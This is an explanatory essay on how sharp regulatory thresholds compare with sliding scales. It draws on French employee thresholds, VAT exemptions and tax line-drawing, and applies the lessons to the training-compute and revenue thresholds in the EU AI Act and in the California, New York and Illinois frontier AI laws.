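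A one-off cost gives firms a reason to wait. A firm that delays its fiftieth hire for a year saves about 8% of the cost, and may find in the meantime that it no longer needs the extra staff. But the rules reduce national output only slightly. Removing them would raise it by just under 0.3% if the number of firms stayed the same, and by about a tenth as much if new firms could enter freely. Applying the rules to every firm would cut output by 2.5%, which supports some kind of exemption.

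Gourio and Roys, commenting on an earlier version of the rival study, suspect that the two estimates are so far apart because that study relies on a power law for firm sizes. Very small and very large firms depart from the power law even in countries without such rules, so fitting the whole range of sizes may count those departures as a cost of regulation. Gourio and Roys fitted their model to firms near the line. Even when they assumed that the whole cost was a recurring tax, their estimate was only 0.15%.

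### A peak on paper

Both studies relied mainly on headcounts that employers reported on their tax returns. When Askenazy and colleagues rebuilt each firm's headcount for 2002 to 2015 from social security records, which list every employee, the peak at 49 employees disappeared.

The pattern of discrepancies points to deliberate under-reporting, although errors in the rebuilt figures could also have blurred a real peak. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than the records showed rose from about 50% to 70% around the line. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out exactly two. Smaller spikes of the same kind continued among firms with more than 70 employees.

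Firms can benefit from under-reporting their headcount because the tax office doesn't check the figure, which rarely affects any tax. Outside unions and most employees can see no other headcount, so they are likely to use it when deciding whether to ask for a works council. About 25% of firms declaring just under 50 employees had a works council or had held elections for one, compared with about 60% of those declaring just over 50. When Askenazy and colleagues sorted firms by reconstructed headcount instead, this share did not jump at 50. Even at around 70 employees, more than half of firms had reported no election.

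Proving that a firm has crossed the line can take years. In a profit-sharing dispute, France's highest civil court accepted in 2017 that a firm had 50.31 employees in November 2004, not the 49.98 its own auditor had calculated.

Many of the firms that under-reported were approaching the line for the first time. Ten years later, they were almost as likely as other firms to declare 50 or more employees. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that under-reporting lets managers put off complying with the rules for a few years.

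This weakens both cost estimates. A firm that declares 49 employees while employing 52 has given up no output, so the peak is a poor measure of lost growth. Gourio and Roys's estimate is affected more because they fitted their model to the peak. Their evidence for a one-off cost may also have another explanation. A firm that has openly declared more than 55 employees has probably set up its works council already, so it has less to gain from hiding staff later.

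Garicano and colleagues report similar results with social security data, because their estimate depends mainly on how much lower the fitted line sits above 50 employees. This fairly answers the objection about the peak, but the estimate still depends on the power law. They also assume that firms above the threshold obey the rules, and many do not.

Part of what firms lose above the line goes to their staff. Firms declaring just over 50 employees made about €1,100 less profit per employee than those declaring just under, or about €55,000 less for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues estimate that works councils and profit sharing account for roughly €40,000 of this. They found no gap in value added per worker, and firms on both sides of the line grew at similar rates.

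The rules still have some cost, since managers would otherwise have little reason to hide staff to escape them. But a loss of 3.4% of GDP is hard to reconcile with these findings.

### Five years above the line

In May 2019 France passed the PACTE law, a broad reform meant to help companies grow. Since January 2020, a firm counts as crossing a threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it. If the firm then spends one full calendar year below the threshold, its duties end at once and return only after another five years above.

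The official headcount is now the average of the previous year's monthly figures, taken from social security declarations. A firm can't avoid the duties by shrinking for a few days in December, as some American banks do. It also has much less room to under-report its headcount.

If the delay applied to the whole one-off cost in Gourio and Roys's estimate, it would cut that cost from about one average salary to about 0.7 of one. But the reform did not cover every duty. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) explain in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?*, a note from the government's strategy institute, that firms still use a separate headcount under the labor code for the works council and the union delegate. The law also moved several duties from 20 employees up to 50, including a contribution to a housing fund and a staff eating area. That relieves firms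 with 20 to 49 employees but makes the jump at 50 larger.

The government argued that waiting until a firm had spent five years above the line before imposing duties would protect firms whose staff numbers fluctuate. In *Amendement no 702*, the Socialist deputies Potier, Battistel and colleagues (2019) objected that a single year below the line would reset the count. They expected firms to plan their avoidance over several years and to cluster around the lines. They proposed that duties begin after three years above the line and end after three years below it. The National Assembly rejected the amendment.

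Under a rule of three consecutive years, a firm could still restart the count by spending one year below the line, but it would have to do so more often. In the invented example, the largest developer to drop below the line would have a natural size of about 151, compared with 180 under the five-year rule.

According to France Stratégie's *Comité de suivi et d'évaluation de la loi PACTE Troisième rapport* (2022), the third official evaluation of the law, the delay may also encourage some hesitant employers to grow past the line, since they can drop back below it before the five years are up. Both predictions could be right. The invented developer of natural size 110 spends four years at full size instead of just under the line, and then drops below it.

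### What the evaluations found

The table shows how many firms had 48 or 49 employees for each firm with 50 or 51. The tax return figures come from the 2025 note and the social security figures from the 2022 evaluation.

| Year | Headcounts on tax returns | Social security headcounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.44 | 1.26 |
| 2019 | 2.22 | 1.27 |
| 2020 | 2.08 | 1.24 |
| 2021 | 2.00 | 1.17 |

Smaller firms are more common, and the power law that Garicano and colleagues estimate would by itself give a ratio of about 1.08. The excess in the social security figures was therefore modest to begin with, and it roughly halved between 2018 and 2021. France Stratégie warns that the fall may not be statistically significant and that the pandemic makes it hard to interpret.

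The ratio on tax returns fell further, but it started falling in 2018, before the law passed. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that employers who know they have five years may feel less need to understate their headcount, or that employers may be copying the official figure, which the agency that collects social security contributions began sending them in 2018. The timing suggests the official figure explains at least the start of the fall.

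Mikayelyan and colleagues found no marked peak just below 50 employees in the social security data for 2018 or 2022. But they did find, on average, about 4,370 more firms a year with 30 to 49 employees than a power law predicts. If the threshold at 50 is the cause, it discourages some firms from growing long before they reach it. They consider this effect modest and allow that something else may explain it, since firm sizes need not follow a power law exactly.

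The excess was about 4,800 firms in both 2015 and 2022, so the reform had not visibly reduced it. Firms did become more likely to cross the line. Of those with 46 to 49 employees, 39% reached 50 within three years in 2015–2018 and 47% in 2019–2022. But the share of firms with 36 to 39 employees that reached 40, where there is no major threshold, rose almost as much, from 40% to 47%. Mikayelyan and colleagues think a strong job market most likely explains both increases.

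They also looked for firms that stayed below the line by creating subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines or taking on more interns and apprentices, who don't count towards the official headcount. They found no sign of any of these. They lacked the data to check for subcontracting, which earlier research found French firms using to get around the thresholds between 1984 and 2003.

Nobody can yet tell from these data whether firms drop below the line to restart the five-year count, because the figures in the 2025 note stop at 2022 and a firm that first crossed the line in 2020 would not complete its fifth year until the end of 2024. Firms' behaviour under the old 12-month rule may be a poor guide. They did not exploit that rule by stopping at 11 months, but they could simply declare 49 employees instead. Now that the headcount comes from social security records, a firm that wants to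 stay below the line has more reason to actually reduce its staff.

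## When a sharp, easily checked line works better

To enforce a single line, officials only need to know which side of it each person or firm is on. A firm with 300 employees is over a 50-employee line even if the count is off by 30. On a sliding scale, officials need an accurate figure for everyone in the phase-in range, and under the French delay they need five years of figures.

Fox and Goldin argue that tax law could still replace many of its sharp lines with sliding scales, which are frequently feasible and can often serve the law's goals better. In the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced by Caron (2019) in *Fox & Goldin*, they went further, calling the dominance of sharp lines "unwarranted" and observing that such lines dominate especially where a classification depends on something other than income. But some of those classifications would be hard to turn into a scale. American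 tax officials use twenty factors to tell an employee from an independent contractor, and Slemrod points out that many are difficult or impossible to measure.

Slemrod also thinks that neither lines nor slopes are better in every case. The economist James Mirrlees's 1971 work implies that if a government could choose any income tax schedule and run it for free, the best one would have no notches. But governments usually choose from a few simple schedules, and one with a notch may do better than a single flat rate. Which is better depends on what each design costs to run and how people respond to it.

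### The cost of each extra actor

A lower threshold brings in more tax but gives the state more taxpayers to administer. Keen and Mintz (2004) derived their formula from this trade-off in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*. The trade-off also counts against a tax that rises gradually from zero at the threshold. Dharmapala and colleagues point out that firms just above the threshold would pay almost nothing, while the state would still bear the full fixed cost of collecting from them.

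Suppose the hypothetical $20 million duty is a payment that rises steadily from zero at size 100 to the full amount at size 150, and that supervising each developer costs the state $2 million. A developer of size 103 pays $1.2 million, so the state loses $0.8 million on it. The state loses money on every developer between sizes 100 and 105.

The notch still costs more than the slope in this case. Under the slope, the state spends $40 million supervising the twenty developers of natural size 100 to 119 that would otherwise have stopped short, but those developers recover $190 million of earnings. The notch would be cheaper only if supervision cost more than $9.5 million per developer, nearly half of the full duty.

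The case for the line is much stronger for small traders. A typical trader at Finland's old VAT threshold would have owed roughly 1,430 euros at the 24% rate, but collecting it would have cost the trader and the tax office an estimated 1,920 euros combined.

Dharmapala and colleagues also describe a compromise, which keeps the exemption but taxes firms lightly just above it. Let y\* be the largest exempt size and y\*\* the smallest size at which any firm chooses to pay the tax. In their model, the best tax on a firm of size y\*\*, after subtracting the cost of collecting it, is

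T(y\*\*) = (y\*\* − y\*) × Tᵉ

Tᵉ is the state's average net revenue per unit of the industry's output. If the firm shrinks from y\*\* to y\*, the state loses T(y\*\*). But customers still want the missing output, so new firms enter to supply it, and the state collects an average of Tᵉ per unit. If the state loses more than it gains when a firm shrinks, it should charge such firms less so that they don't shrink.

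For example, if firms up to size 100 are exempt, the smallest taxpayer has a size of 120 and the average rate is $0.1 million per unit, that taxpayer should owe $2 million plus the cost of collection. It would owe $12 million plus that cost if it paid the average rate on its whole output. The best schedule therefore still has a jump in tax, but a much smaller one. Dharmapala and colleagues accept that such a schedule would cost more to run than a flat rate, and their model assumes that firms cannot split up to avoid tax.

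The model also gives a reason to avoid very low thresholds. If the threshold is so low that only a few firms find it worth shrinking to qualify for the exemption, those firms lose nearly as much profit by shrinking as they save in tax. The state also loses the tax they would have paid, so it would do better to exempt no firms.

### When bunching does some good

Kaplow finds that when firms' output does harm, their incentive to drop below an exemption threshold can be too weak as well as too strong, so bunching just below it may not be as wasteful as it usually looks.

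If the invented developer of natural size 120 stops just under 100, it saves the $20 million cost of the duty and gives up $20 million of earnings. If the duty consists of work such as safety testing, these amounts also cancel out for society, which leaves only the change in harm to other people. If the duty reduces the harm from each unit of size by 10%, the developer at full size does as much harm as 108 unregulated units, so stopping at 100 reduces total harm. If the duty halves the harm per unit, the developer at full size does as much harm as 60 unregulated units, so stopping at 100 increases total harm. Total harm is the same at either size if the duty reduces the harm per unit by one-sixth.

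In Kaplow's model, higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption, because a firm that is indifferent between staying below the line and crossing it would save exactly as much in compliance costs by staying below as it would lose in earnings. He also describes a case in which every firm stays below the line, so the rule applies to nobody, yet society still gains. Each firm had been producing until its last units earned it almost nothing, so cutting those units costs the firms little and removes all the harm the units caused.

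A sliding scale would remove this benefit because it encourages firms to grow. So a sharp line has an advantage when the duty does little to make a large actor safer and the actor's growth is harmful. When the duty works well, it matters more to keep actors covered by it. Kaplow cites research on American securities law that found some firms stayed small to avoid stricter reporting, and that their reports were worse than those of moderately larger firms.

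*Tax Evasion, Efficiency, and Bunching in the Presence of Enforcement Notches* (Hungerman, 2021) describes another case in which bunching can go with a better outcome. In its model, the tax office checks incomes only up to a certain level, such as the amount an employer reports. Someone who earns $50,000 in wages and $10,000 from side work might declare only the wages. At a tax rate of 20%, she pays $10,000 and keeps all of the next dollar she earns from side work. If the rate rises to 25%, she pays $12,500 but has no new reason to work less. So when more people bunch at the checked amount, the tax discourages fewer people from working.

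The result doesn't hold for people who find it too costly to hide the rest of their income, and the model doesn't account for unfairness towards people who can't hide any. Hungerman also notes that a 2020 study by Lockwood reached the opposite conclusion for notches in tax rates, where bunching lowers welfare even if people can evade the tax. A costly duty that starts at a line is closer to Lockwood's case. But the two studies together show that ranking designs by the number of actors below a line requires some knowledge of why those actors are there.

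### Paying only for a change in behavior

A government that subsidizes every unit of an activity pays mostly for things people would have done anyway. In *Notches*, Blinder and Rosen argue that a notch can be a good way to encourage an activity such as giving to charity. In their simulations, notched schemes could be more efficient than ones that pay the same amount per unit. They agree that notches deserve their bad reputation in programs such as public housing, where a household can lose its whole benefit by earning slightly more.

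Suppose three people would give $200, $900 and $2,000 to charity without any subsidy. A 10% subsidy on every dollar costs the government $310 before anyone gives more. A $100 grant to everyone who gives at least $1,000 costs $200, including the grant to the middle donor, who has a strong incentive to give another $100 because the grant repays all of it. The grant gives no incentive to the smallest donor, who is too far from the line, and the largest donor receives $100 without giving any more.

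This argument counts against paying a constant rate from the first dollar, which a sliding scale need not do. The government could pay 50 cents for each dollar given between $900 and $1,100, so the payment would rise gradually and cost at most $200 for these three donors. The middle donor would get back only half of each extra dollar but could earn the subsidy on twice as many dollars, so the notch may or may not raise more than this scale. Slemrod accepts that a notch may help when a government can't use a more flexible schedule, but adds that Blinder and Rosen did not derive their result from a full model of the best tax system.

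Notches can produce a strong response. Gerster and Lamp (2024), in *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production*, studied German factories that qualified for exemption from a large electricity tax. The exempt plants used more electricity, and the increase was larger when the design had a notch, so that a plant passing the threshold also saved tax on electricity it would have used anyway. A strong response is useful only if the line rewards something the legislature wants. A duty that starts above a line rewards staying small, which legislatures seldom intend.

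### Whether people notice and understand the rule

People may also notice a notch when they would miss a slope. Most Finnish firms just above the VAT line failed to claim the sliding relief in its early years, which suggests that people can overlook a gradual schedule. But Slemrod wrote in 2013 that there was little evidence on whether people notice or understand notches better than smooth schedules. People might also misunderstand a notch and act against their own interest.

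Romano (2023), in *Cognitive Bias as a Factor in Determining the Efficiency of Sliding Scales*, replies to Fox and Goldin. He argues that sliding scales are usually more complex, which leads people to make systematic mistakes, and that predictions of large gains assume people choose what is best for them. His example is tax residence. A country could tax people as residents once they have spent a set number of days there, or tax them on a share of their income that rises with each day. A visitor deciding whether to stay another week can easily count days up to a limit, but under the scale has to work out what that week will cost in tax.

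Germany has used continuously rising tax rates since 2004, which shows that a state can run a complex schedule. In 2010, someone with a taxable income of 10,000 euros paid about 316 euros and faced a rate of about 17.7% on the next euro. Few people could work out these figures without software. Slemrod reports that tax economists had typically assumed such a system would be too expensive to administer, and that some attribute its success to electronic filing with government-provided software.

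This evidence is a better answer to the objection about administration than to Romano's. Software calculates the tax only after people have earned the money, so they may still misjudge the rate when they decide how much to work. But mistakes cost less on a slope. A developer that expects to finish at size 99 and ends up at 101 owes $20 million under the notch and $0.4 million under the 50-unit slope. People make mistakes under notches too, as the miscalculated tax returns in Pakistan suggest. Romano's objection is strongest where a smooth formula leads many people to make the same error, because small errors in the same direction can add up.

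### Who has a reason to dispute the result

In Slemrod's example, when a professor grades from 0 to 100, every student has a reason to argue for another point. With only letter grades, just the students close to a boundary do, but they argue harder. Slemrod suggests that professors may therefore prefer not to reveal who came close.

The same applies to a duty that depends on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose the $20 million duty applies to any AI model that scores at least 50%, and one developer's model scores at each whole percentage point. For $1 million, a developer can challenge the marking and take two points off its score. Only the developers at 50% and 51% can escape the duty this way, so only they have a reason to challenge. Each would spend up to $20 million to win.

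Now suppose the duty rises evenly from nothing at 40% to $20 million at 60%, so each point is worth $1 million. Nineteen developers, from 42% to 60%, can save $2 million by spending $1 million. If every challenge costs $1 million, disputes cost $19 million under the scale and $2 million under the line. But the two developers near the line can afford better lawyers, more experts and several appeals. If each spends more than $9.5 million, their disputes cost more than all nineteen under the scale.

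A sharp line therefore works better than a sliding scale when a dispute costs about the same whatever is at stake, as with a routine request to re-mark a test. If the parties can keep spending more to try to win, the scale works better.

### A noisy test score

Test scores also vary by chance. Suppose a model's true score is 52%, meaning that it would answer 52% of an endless supply of similar questions correctly. On a test of 200 questions, the standard deviation of its score is

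√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 200) = 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. If the line is at 50%, the model falls below it in about 26% of runs.

If the developer may run the test five times with fresh questions and submit the lowest score, the duty applies only if all five scores are at or above the line. The chance of avoiding it is 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78%. On the scale from 40% to 60%, the lowest of five scores is on average about four points below the true score, which reduces the developer's obligation by about a fifth of the full duty.

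The table compares several ways of setting the score, assuming that the answers are independent of one another and that the full duty costs $20 million.

| How officials set the score | Chance of escaping the line | Average duty with the line | Average duty on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 200 questions | 26% | $14.8 million | $12.0 million |
| Lowest of five runs | 78% | $4.4 million | $7.9 million |
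| Average of five runs | 10% | $18.1 million | $12.0 million |
| One run of 2,000 questions | 3.5% | $19.3 million | $12.0 million |

For this model, choosing the lowest score saves about $10.4 million with the line and $4.1 million on the scale. For a model further from the line, with a true score of 58%, running the test five times instead of once saves the developer about $3.5 million on the scale but only about $0.7 million with the line, because even the lowest score is usually above 50%. The scale makes repeated testing less rewarding near the line, but worthwhile for almost every developer whose model falls inside the range.

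Better measurement helps both designs. A longer test brings every score closer to the model's true score, and a rule that averages all runs stops the developer from choosing among them. Averaging works only if officials know about every run, including any the developer would rather not mention. Counting only the highest of the five scores would not be a safe substitute, because a model with a true score of 48% would then have an 84% chance of falling under a duty meant for models at 50% or more.

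Random error is therefore a reason to prefer a scale when many models score close to the line and the test is short. If most models score either 20% or 80%, a line at 50% rarely misclassifies one, and a scale would only add work.

### Drawing the line where it is hard to avoid

A legislature that keeps a single threshold can base it on a measure that is expensive for actors to change. In the invented example, if each unit cost $4 million to give up instead of $1 million, the range above the threshold that actors avoid would shrink from 20 units to five.

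*Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* (Weisbach, 1999) describes an American reform of this kind. The United States taxes a business's profits twice if it counts as a corporation and once if it counts as a partnership. Officials used to decide which it was by four factors, including whether the business had centralized management and an unlimited life. Lawyers could arrange these almost at will. For instance, a business did not count as having an unlimited life if a member's death would formally dissolve it, even if the other members could agree to carry on.

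In the 1990s the Treasury replaced the four factors with a line based roughly on whether investors can trade the business's shares publicly. A company that needs money from the public can't easily give up public trading. Weisbach argues that the old test had led people to rearrange their businesses without raising much tax. But he reports signs that the reform lost more revenue than expected, partly because multinationals used it to create entities that count as corporations abroad and partnerships in the United States.

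A line between two kinds of product can encourage companies to invent something in between. Slemrod mentions an Indonesian tax advantage for motorcycles, which led to a three-wheeled model with long benches for up to eight passengers. His work with Kleven suggests drawing the line close to the product with the lower tax, so that nothing much like a car can qualify as a motorcycle.

### Counting related activities together

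Splitting requires a different remedy. Suppose any developer of natural size below 200 can divide itself into two companies, each smaller than 100, for $5 million. Developers of natural size 100 to 104 stop just short of the line as before, but those from 105 to 199 do at least as well by splitting. If there is one developer at each whole-number natural size, 95 split, and no developer of natural size 100 to 199 performs the duty. Splitting costs $475 million in total, and the five that stop short give up another $10 million.

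If the law counts companies with the same owner as one, splitting no longer helps. Eighty developers now perform the duty. The other twenty stop just under 100 and give up $190 million. The rule reduces the waste by more than half, but fifteen developers that used to split now shrink instead.

A sliding scale would need the same rule. On the slope from 100 to 150, a developer of natural size 150 owes $20 million and could still avoid all of it by spending $5 million to split. Only developers smaller than 112.5, which owe less than $5 million, would have no reason to split.

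Rules about related activities need limits of their own, and people can plan around those too. Weisbach gives the example of investors who wanted cash from shares that had risen in value, without paying tax on a sale. They borrowed identical shares and sold those instead. Any later gain on one set of shares exactly offset a loss on the other, so the investors had in effect sold their original shares while still legally holding them. In 1997 Congress began to treat this as a sale. Weisbach doubts that the change helped much. The new rule was more complex, it still treated very similar transactions differently, and he thought taxpayers could probably avoid it just as easily.

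Enforcing such a rule depends partly on what officials can find out. They can usually trace common ownership through public records, but an agreement between unrelated companies to share a project is harder to discover. Companies that really are separate may also have to prove it.

### Letting officials designate actors below the line

Officials could instead have the power to impose the duty on particular actors below the line. Unlike a rule that adds sizes together, this power can reach a single small actor that is unusually dangerous. It can also weaken the incentive to stay just below the line. If each developer that stops just under 100 has a probability p of being designated in this way, it expects to pay $20 million × p. The range of sizes that developers avoid then narrows from 20 units to 20 × (1 − p).

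But officials can't see a developer's natural size. If they designate a quarter of all developers between 90 and 99, because bunching usually appears there, each developer in that range expects to pay $5 million. The avoided range above 100 narrows to 15 units, but the predictable use of discretion creates another tier at 90, so developers of natural size 90 to 94 now do better by shrinking to just under 90.

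Officials could judge each case by its danger, so that no particular size would guarantee an exemption. But honest developers would also find it harder to plan, and the uncertainty may not last. Slemrod expects people to bunch even around the twenty-factor test for who counts as an employee, once regulations and rulings make clear which combinations of factors qualify.

Officials may also fail to use a power they have. In 1969 Congress authorized the Treasury to decide which corporate securities count as debt, whose interest a company can deduct, and which count as shares. Weisbach recounts that the Treasury took eleven years to propose rules, finalized them quickly and then postponed them twice after criticism. Meanwhile, investment bankers designed a security that counted as debt under the new rules, although no court would previously have accepted it as debt. The Treasury withdrew the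 rules before they took effect.

A power to designate is therefore most useful where officials deal with few actors and can inspect each one closely. Where there are thousands of small traders, a rule that counts related businesses together is cheaper and more predictable. A law can also use both, as the British VAT rules on artificial splits do. The EU's AI Act instead lets the European Commission designate models below its training-compute threshold.

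## What changes at the lines in current AI laws

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws with duties that begin at a set amount of training compute. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the first compute threshold came in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it, but all three states adopted the same number. The EU's main threshold is a tenth as high, at 10²⁵ operations.

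The EU's duties for AI models have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois law starts on the same day but delays some duties until 2028, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

### Two lines in Europe

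The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The threshold was 10²² in an earlier draft, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

A developer above this line must document how it built and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model openly are exempt from the first two duties.

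The Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, such as a risk to public safety across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It has to assess and reduce the risks continuously, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

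The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the line. It considers the model's size, training data and test results, and how many businesses use it. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission has broad leeway to decide which models match "the most advanced models", a standard that will change as those models improve. A developer with an unusually capable model at 9 × 10²⁴ operations therefore can't count on escaping the heavier duties, though one with a mediocre model at the same level probably can. This reduces the reward for keeping a highly capable model just below the line, which is the case that matters most.

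The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the line is at 3 × 10²⁴. Duties increase only slightly at that line, because the company then has to document only its modification.

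### How developers count operations

Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025 let developers estimate training compute in two ways. The first starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

A developer with 10,000 chips, each running at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

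The second method starts from the design of the model. For the most common kind of language model, the usual approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's main line.

Estimates may be off by up to 30%, according to PPC Land. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used as many as 1.17 × 10²⁵. With the same margin of error, a trader near the British VAT threshold of £90,000 could be off by £27,000. If the two methods give different answers close to the line, the developer has a reason to submit the lower one.

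The error matters less for models further from a line. The EU's two lines are a factor of 100 apart, so few developers between them could end up in the wrong tier by mistake.

### Three states with two measures

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely followed the California law and use the same compute and revenue lines.

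*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three laws and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Most of the differences are in what large developers must do.

| Law | Line | Duties that begin there |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²³ operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
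| EU | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Notification, testing, assessing and reducing systemic risks, incident reports, security |
| EU | Modification using over a third of the original compute | Documentation of the modification |
| All three states | 10²⁶ operations | Short public report on each new frontier model, incident reports (within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois), no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
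| All three states | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports on risks from internal use |
| New York only | Same as above | Disclosure statement every two years, share of the state's costs |
| Illinois only | Same as above | Disclosure statement every year, share of the state's costs, independent audit every year from 2028 |

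The EU's tiers depend on training compute, with one set of duties starting at 10²³ and another at 10²⁵. The tiers in US state laws depend on revenue, so they help a start-up that trains a very large model before it has many customers. They don't phase in duties for a company that already has high revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue and no model above 10²⁶ has none of the duties in the state laws. Once it starts to train such a model, it becomes a large frontier developer and takes on nearly all of those duties at once.

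A developer spends less on compliance the second time it crosses the line, because it already has a framework and a way of reporting incidents. The next frontier model mainly requires another public report and another risk assessment. The line resembles the French threshold of 50 employees, as Gourio and Roys model it, in that most of the cost comes with the first crossing.

The laws also count related revenue and compute together. The revenue test includes affiliated companies, so a developer can't escape it by moving sales to a subsidiary. The compute test includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good answers). But a company is a frontier developer only if it used enough compute itself to cross the threshold. A start-up that makes small changes to another company's frontier model has no duties under the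 state laws, and usually none under the EU's one-third rule.

The obligations also take effect after short delays. A company whose sales first pass $500 million in 2026 doesn't become a large developer until 1 January 2027. In Illinois, a new large developer has a further 90 days before its audit duty begins. At the 8% discount rate used earlier, the 90-day wait reduces the present value of the first audit's cost by only about 2%.

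The EU and the states set their lines at different places, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is subject to all the EU's duties but none of the states'. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope, and that such details have blocked legislation before.

### How large the jumps are

There seem to be no published estimates of what these duties cost developers, so the size of each jump has to be judged from what the duties involve.

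For a small developer in the United States, the added obligations at 10²⁶ look minor. The public report covers basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A developer can include these in the document it would normally publish with a new model. It can publish the report and release the model on the same day, without waiting for approval. Under all three laws, only large developers can be fined.

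The training run costs far more. Chips running at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second need about 69 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million.

Large developers have more to do, but much of it isn't new to them. The California legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Under California's law, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework and must send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of frontier models. The audit Illinois requires is probably the most expensive addition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the most significant difference between the three laws.

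The fines give a rough idea of how much a purely selfish developer would spend on complying. The maximum fine in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that ignored the Illinois law for a year might commit six violations by failing to publish a framework, skipping the audit and missing four quarterly reports. The maximum fines would total $16 million, or 0.16% of $10 billion in revenue. By comparison, the hypothetical duty in the earlier sections took a fifth of what a developer earned at the line. Real developers also care about lawsuits and their reputation, so they have more reason to comply than the fines alone give them.

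New York and Illinois also charge large developers pro rata shares of what it costs the state to run the law, so being above the line costs more when other developers stay below it. If the state's cost is $6 million and is split equally, six large developers would pay $1 million each, but three would pay $2 million each.

The $500 million revenue line probably leads very few companies to limit their sales. Suppose the heavier duties cost $10 million a year and a developer keeps 50 cents of each additional dollar of sales. Crossing the line would then leave the developer worse off only if its revenue ended up between $500 million and $520 million. A company whose revenue triples every year would pass through that range in about two weeks.

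### Why compute is easier to give up than revenue

Governments regulate banks more strictly as they get larger, and banks still try to grow. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), argues that compute thresholds are different because compute is a cost. Companies would want to achieve the same results with less of it even without a law, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the largest developers.

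His argument implies that g, the gain from each further unit, is small in the formula J/g for the width of the avoided range. A developer gains very little from the last part of a training run because, if it has chosen the run's size well, the last operation is worth only about what it costs.

Suppose each doubling of compute adds the same amount of value to a model and a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $140 million. If a developer whose most profitable run would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations stops at the 10²⁶ line, it gives up about $30.6 million of value but saves $28 million of compute, for a net loss of $2.6 million. If crossing the line triggered a duty costing $5 million, every developer whose most profitable run is between 10²⁶ and about 1.28 × 10²⁶ operations would stop at the line. A developer whose most profitable run is 2 × 10²⁶ operations would cross it, because stopping would cost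 $54 million.

By this reasoning, a compute line strongly affects developers that want models just above it, but not those that want much larger ones. Ball acknowledges that frontier developers aim for massive scale. Falling behind a competitor might also harm them more than this simple formula implies.

The contrast with other thresholds is also only partial. Employees are a cost too, and many laws start to apply at a certain number of staff. But a company has to turn away money to stay below a revenue threshold.

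Before its law took effect, New York moved in this direction by replacing its compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue line, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The same amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%. Under the original version, a developer could have been fined up to $10 million the first time it broke the law and up to $30 million each time after that. Both changes weaken the incentive to stay small, although the lower fines also weaken the incentive to comply.

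Developers may also be able to improve a model by technical means that a count of training operations captures poorly.

### Anthropic's models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the first substantial evidence of where a leading developer's models stand relative to the 10²⁶-operation line. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier, and many "used considerably less". According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

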